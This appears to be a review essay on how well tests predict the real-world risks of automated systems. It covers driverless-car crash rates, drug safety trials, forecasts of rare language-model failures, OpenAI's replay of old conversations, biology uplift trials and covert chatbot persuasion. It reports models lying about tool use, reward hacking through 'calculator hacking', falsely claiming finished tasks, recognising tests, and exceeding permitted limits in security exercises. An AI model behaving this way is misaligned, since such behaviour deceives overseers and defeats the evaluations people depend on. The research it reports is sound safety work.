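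Researchers outside the company have reached similar conclusions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years Waymo had to report even trivial contact, such as a scrape in a car park, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard Waymo had 64 crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes another comparison, based on insurance claims, that also found a substantial reduction.

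The evidence is good for injuries and weak for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate there would have been only about 1.1. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same clean record. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2. (This human rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash.)

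At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet with one or none would be clearly better, but a fleet with two might have been lucky. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries because it does not think it has driven enough miles to test them separately. It has other evidence about deaths, including a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of known crashes cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds.

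Assessors also have to decide which deaths to count. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo travelling in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, as the figures for human drivers do. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. This is a real benefit, but passengers can learn little from it about their own risk.

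The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of Waymo's software. Littlewood would advise restarting the count after each change. Waymo combines the versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Its record is therefore better evidence about the service as a whole than about the version now on the road. It is no evidence about other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

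### Medicines

Under a guideline that regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed in 1994, about 1,500 people should have taken a drug before it is approved for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening. About 100 of them should have taken it for a year. If none of the 1,500 suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500. If a problem appears only after a year of treatment and none of the 100 has it, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

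The rule of three applies only when the drug causes nearly every case of the harm. Heart attacks, for example, also happen to people who don't take the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have one in a year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. In a year-long trial with 1,500 people taking the drug and 1,500 taking a placebo, there would be about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, a difference that chance often produces. If 10 million people then took the drug, it would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks a year.

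*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and counted safety withdrawals, new warnings of the most serious kind and public alerts about newly discovered risks. Of these drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first was 4.2 years. Only three of the 71 were withdrawn, and doctors could keep prescribing the other 68 with a better idea of their dangers.

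## Can tests forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use?

Tests can forecast many kinds of misbehaviour fairly well if the test inputs resemble real use and the misbehaviour is not too rare. The zero-failure bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate itself. A team mostly from Anthropic measured how close a model came to failing on each input, then extrapolated to a much larger number of inputs. OpenAI had a new model respond in old conversations, counted the bad responses and compared the results with what happened in real use after release.

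### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. This measure distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in a thousand attempts from one that does so once in a billion, whereas a test that takes one answer per query would usually record only a refusal for both.

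Much of the danger in a large release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A larger number of queries tends to include more extreme ones, just as a longer record of river levels tends to include a higher flood. To predict how fast the maximum rises, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, but it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise bunch up near zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, and 0.1% has a score of −1.93. Let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S should fall along a straight line:

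log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should lie roughly where S = 1/n, so they extend the line to that point and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. About one query in 1,000 therefore reaches a score of −1.93, and about one in 100 reaches −2.22. On a line through these two points, the score rises by 0.29 for every tenfold increase in queries. (The real method fits the line to all ten of the highest scores.)

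| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

If the developer sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, it would probably see no failures. But the worst of a million queries is forecast to produce a failure about once in 18 attempts.

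The same line gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold. In the example, roughly one query in a million has an elicitation probability above 5%. Another useful estimate is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once. This risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one, the aggregate risk is 63%.

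The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, and the line belongs to the type called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel type partly by analogy with how language models improve steadily with more training, and then compared its forecasts with data. The ten scores from a small test may not be extreme enough for the line to hold.

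For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers gave these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants. They made forecasts from as few as 100 queries and compared them with the actual results for up to 90,000 queries.

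When tests of 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of how likely the worst query was to elicit misbehavior were that accurate 72% of the time, across a wider range of settings that included tests of only 100 queries and extrapolations of up to 900-fold.

Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so the biggest misses probably involved tiny probabilities.

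Jones and colleagues compared the line with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the forecast for extreme ones. The log-normal method's average error for the worst query was a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk about 70% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence. The difference between the methods was larger for the share of queries above a threshold, where the line was typically wrong by a factor of about six and the log-normal method by a factor of thousands.

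Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass through the model. They did not count the same instructions in different words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained a key term. They correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce a key term more than half the time in 75% of cases. However, sampling takes a lot of compute, and 100 answers are far too few to measure a probability of one in 10,000.

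The researchers also tried to forecast harmful choices that no user had requested. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

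All of these forecasts depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both from the same pool. In real use, the distribution can change because attackers change their approach when a query fails and new users bring new kinds of request. The experiments also extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude at most. A developer with 1,000 test queries and a service that handles billions a day would have to extrapolate across six orders of magnitude.

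### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation gets closer to the right distribution by starting from real conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next response, under conditions as close as possible to the real service. An automated audit then searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers finalise the grading instructions for each kind and use the share of responses that a grading model flags as the forecast. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

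Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the rates cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

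The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. They had not yet looked at the outcomes when they made the new forecasts, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the outcomes. However, OpenAI did not have the new forecasts when it decided to release the model.

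It is easiest to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", a collection of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time.

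These percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six mistakes were ties on extremist content, because no model failed any prompt in that category. Without the ties, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead. But it is reasonable to count the ties as mistakes, because a test that every model passes can't help predict a change.

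The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing changed since GPT-5.2.

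In the main statistical test for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this assumption of no change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, and researchers usually want less than 0.05 to claim an improvement. GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the assumption hard to improve on. The simulation's errors were smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

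A developer mainly wants to know what will change, and assuming no change can never reveal that. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. It also predicted that the rate of made-up facts would fall from 268 to 127, but it rose to 322. A developer who had only these two forecasts would not have known which one to believe.

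### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before that release, but they ran the audit afterwards. The behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that an audit would find rarer ones.

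The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the rate tripled from one model to the other when the simulation had predicted a steep fall.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations using the same model. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any difference in the rate of misbehavior had to come from the simulated environment. To measure how much the change in conversations mattered, they also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's period and compared the results with those from its own conversations.

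The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the simulation generated responses with different software from the real service, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected. Engineers can improve a simulated environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. But errors from the environment and errors from changes in conversations sometimes cancelled out, so correcting the environment could make some forecasts worse. The changes in conversations may also have mattered little only because each GPT-5 model was so similar to the one before.

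Misbehavior rates can change while the same model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Developers could reduce this problem by replaying only the most recent conversations. But OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation.

### Agents and public conversations

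Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original task. If the developer connected an unreleased model to live systems, the test could cause the damage it was supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to imitate the tools. This second model has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses, as well as read-only access to network services.

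Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitation model had none of the extra material. With all of the material, the figure was 49.5%, which is close to chance. In the later simulation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and it chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but a more capable model might still notice the difference.

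Outside researchers cannot obtain recent private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method on the public dataset WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that its million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the public was using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate when tested on these old conversations as in real use.

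Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for types of misbehaviour that mostly involve agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for other types. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for misbehaviour in the responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Ranking these models by their WildChat results and by their Petri scores gave the same order for 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll do not know why. A model's everyday faults may be a good indication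 of how it will behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults too, in which case the agreement is no evidence about serious misbehaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can also distort a forecast. The most direct way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one was 76% to 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than that developer's older ones.

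A model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that gives only a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

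Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in six fairly small open-weight models. In every model, they found internal activity that helped distinguish test questions from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the internal activity hardly predicted which responses would contain one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

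Models are less likely to recognise a test built from real conversations, because these lack the usual signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A simulated conversation is a real one in which only the last response is new. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

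This advantage may shrink as models improve. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness the models expressed therefore does not explain the improvement, although unexpressed awareness might.

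The old model's writing style may be another clue, because a replayed conversation still contains the old model's earlier responses and a new model might notice that it did not write them. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they asked, even after they replaced up to nine of the last messages.

Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several other studies. Schoen and colleagues edited a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, and this changed how often the model acted covertly. But Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in open-weight models and found small effects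 at most. Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested. This is only a correlation, and models may mention tests mainly in artificial scenarios where the safe choice is also obvious.

Deckenbach and colleagues found that models may behave more safely after learning about evaluations during training, even if they never mention being tested. If so, removing every response in which a model says it suspects a test would not make the remaining results reliable.

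Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are not real, its 60 attacks in 499 runs are weaker evidence of danger. But the institute notes that, in real incidents, models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. The institute was still investigating the question when OpenAI released Astra.

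### Rare failures, new systems and harm outside the conversation

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest adding more risky conversations to the sample and correcting for this when estimating the failure rate. For example, if a risky topic makes up 1% of real conversations but 50% of the sample, each failure on that topic should count as one-fiftieth of a failure. A developer could also measure elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolate as Jones and colleagues did. Both approaches still depend on having old conversations that resemble the dangerous new ones.

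A system with no predecessor has no old conversations to replay. Its developer can write queries or borrow them from another product, but the forecast will then apply to those queries rather than the ones customers eventually send. A successor can have the same problem if it does something new. If a model is the first to manage a company's payments, the old conversations contain no payment tasks to test it on, and a larger sample of them would not help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model's abilities expand suddenly.

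Both methods also count responses rather than the harm that follows from them. In the weeks after GPT-5.4's release, graders flagged about 32 responses in every 100,000 for encouraging emotional reliance, three times the forecast. Even a perfect forecast of that rate would not have shown how many people came to depend on the model, or how they would have fared without it. The elicitation probability for a set of dangerous instructions does not show whether the person who receives them can carry them out. Harm could also occur without any response that a grader would flag, for example if a company uses a model to replace its junior staff.

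## Do capability tests show what people will be able to do with a system?

Capability tests show what a model can do when an expert sets the task, which may be much more than an untrained person can achieve with its help. Developers worry about this difference most in biology, where a model might teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. By 2025, the best models were outscoring specialists on tests of biological knowledge. In two studies from February 2026, researchers gave models of that generation to novices. The novices became about four times as accurate on work at a computer, but in a laboratory they completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

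### From a test score to a person's success

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on such questions in early 2025, even though each virologist answered questions from their own specialty. An assessor who concludes from this that o3 would help a novice make a virus assumes that the novice will ask good questions, notice wrong answers and have the manual skill to follow the right ones. The assessor also assumes that the novice could not have found the same help elsewhere.

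All of these assumptions can fail. The test questions include the relevant details in technical language, but a novice whose cell cultures are dying may not know which details to mention. A novice may spend a week following a wrong answer that a virologist might reject at once. Lab work also takes manual skill, which a written answer cannot provide. Even a model with a high score adds nothing at a step that a free video explains just as well.

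Suppose a procedure involves ten decisions and the model gives correct advice on 90% of them. A novice who follows all the advice gets every decision right 35% of the time (0.9^10). A novice with only the internet makes each decision correctly 80% of the time and gets all ten right 11% of the time. If one person in five has the manual skill to carry out a correct plan, the model raises the chance of finishing from 2% to 7%. The chance still more than triples, but the gain is 5 percentage points instead of 24. A user who could catch half of the model's errors would finish 12% of the time. The benchmark measures only the model's 90% accuracy, not the other figures in this calculation.

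Low scores used to be more informative than high ones. METR explains that developers could help to rule out a danger by showing that their models did worse than experts, since a model that does not know the answer cannot teach it. Models now beat experts on most of these tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks no longer give useful information, though recent models have improved on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that on three of four knowledge benchmarks, Sol beat every model the organisation had tested before.

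Harder or more realistic tests will help with part of the problem. Older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) therefore introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. But these tasks still test the model alone. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who do not.

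### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared how people did with and without models on biology tasks that can be done on a computer. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, and most of them did a single task, either with models or without. Participants working with models could use several together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

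Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of the four. The experts could use the internet but not models, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the novices may have done better partly because they had more time.

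The models often scored higher alone than they did with a novice in charge, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Real novices might do worse, because the participants began with questions that experts had written and did not have to work out what to ask. Some participants also had experience in testing models and writing prompts. Six of the eight sets of tasks relied on the same ten people, a small group from which to draw conclusions about novices in general.

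### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use models. Over the next eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

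The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such conversations.

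Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

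The bottom row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, as did five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or having raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

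With so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the group with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the success rate that actually occurred without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is good evidence only against a very large effect.

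Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. The task of keeping cells alive adds a lot of information, because it gives 53 successes to compare with 42, instead of 4 with 5. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. The researchers did not plan this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but other versions of the statistical model gave similar estimates.

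The group with models also got further through the tasks. A larger share of that group completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the group managed to keep cells alive about six days sooner than the other group. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. Someone who stops one step short still has no virus, though some of those people might have finished with a few more weeks or a slightly better model.

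### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The two studies used models of the same generation, yet the interval for the computer tasks starts almost exactly where the interval for the laboratory tasks ends. The studies measured different things in different people, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from the change of setting. Assessors need to know why the models were less useful in the laboratory. A model with more knowledge will not help much if the obstacle was a lack of manual skill, but the next model might remove the obstacle if it was bad advice.

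Hong and colleagues found signs that participants struggled to use the models well. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a model can often judge a sample better from a photograph than from a beginner's description. However, people who used the models more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

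*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a review of the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had requested the right materials but only 12 finished, so lack of manual skill appeared to be the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of the original 56 (21%).

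Choosing the materials required no laboratory skill, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The 29 people were probably more able than the rest, so better advice would not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. But the trial now looks more like a measurement of what models could do in the summer of 2025 than proof of a lasting barrier.

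### Newer models arrive before the results

A trial of this kind takes much longer than a developer has before a release. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, says it took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. A developer may have only days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is less than the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, at about $2.9 million. METR thinks it is harder to find people who can organise such a trial than to find the money.

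METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. Each trial would measure how much a model with a given benchmark score helps people in practice. If the effect were larger than expected, developers could tighten safeguards on models already in use. METR accepts that this plan fails when a release cannot be reversed, as with open-weight models, or when even a few months of higher risk would be intolerable. The plan also needs benchmarks that still distinguish new models from old ones, and according to Ellison and colleagues, many existing tasks no longer do. Because safeguards take months to develop, METR advises developers to build them before a trial reveals an urgent need.

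Anthropic has run trials with 2026 models, but they were small and participants only wrote plans. In one it reported in April, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than the six people who had only the internet. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

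The model also wrote five protocols without a human participant, and these contained 4.0 critical errors on average, so the biologists seem to have added little. As models take over more of the planning, knowing what to ask may matter less, but manual skill will matter as much as before. Only a laboratory trial can test this, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

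### Do skilled users matter more?

Critics of the novice trials argue that people with some training are the greater danger. Such people can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so they will benefit from a better model before novices do. A developer that waits until novices succeed in a trial will notice the danger late. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

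Some evidence suggests that skill helps people use a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model tended to assure users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and it readily revised its plans when they objected. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

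Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. All the biologists had PhD-level training, so the exercise provides little evidence about novices. It also had no comparison teams working without a model, though seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without one.

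The main reply to the critics is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with PhDs in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk. This ratio may well be realistic today, since a novice's chance of success is close to zero. But because there are so many novices, a small increase in their chance of success could add more risk than a large increase for experts.

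Trials with experts would therefore give the earliest warning, and trials with novices would show when the danger had spread to many more people. Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and differ so much that two small groups may be unequal by chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do similar tasks with and without a model and comparing the results, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten participants. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

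### Exposure in a trial and in ordinary use

The participants in the laboratory trial used the models because the researchers had given them a task and the means to do it. An attacker would also seek out a model's help, so this part of the trial was fairly realistic, but other parts were not. The participants could work only during their sessions and could not ask anyone for advice, whereas an attacker could work for months and consult an expert under a false pretext. On the other hand, an attacker would have to obtain equipment and put the steps together, while Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks.

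Political persuasion is different because the person at risk has no reason to seek it out. In most experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. These experiments measure the effects of such conversations, but not how often people would have them in ordinary life.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both. They built their own chatbot and gave registered voters from three American states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At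 the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412), about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also calculated how many people would change their vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert argument shifted 1% of the vote (−1.6 to 3.7 percentage points), and the open conversation shifted 21% (16.9 to 24.9).

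Many people in the covert group never encountered the argument. After five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them, so Velez and colleagues added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to everyone's home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned it to 60% of the group, but still in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to many everyday topics.

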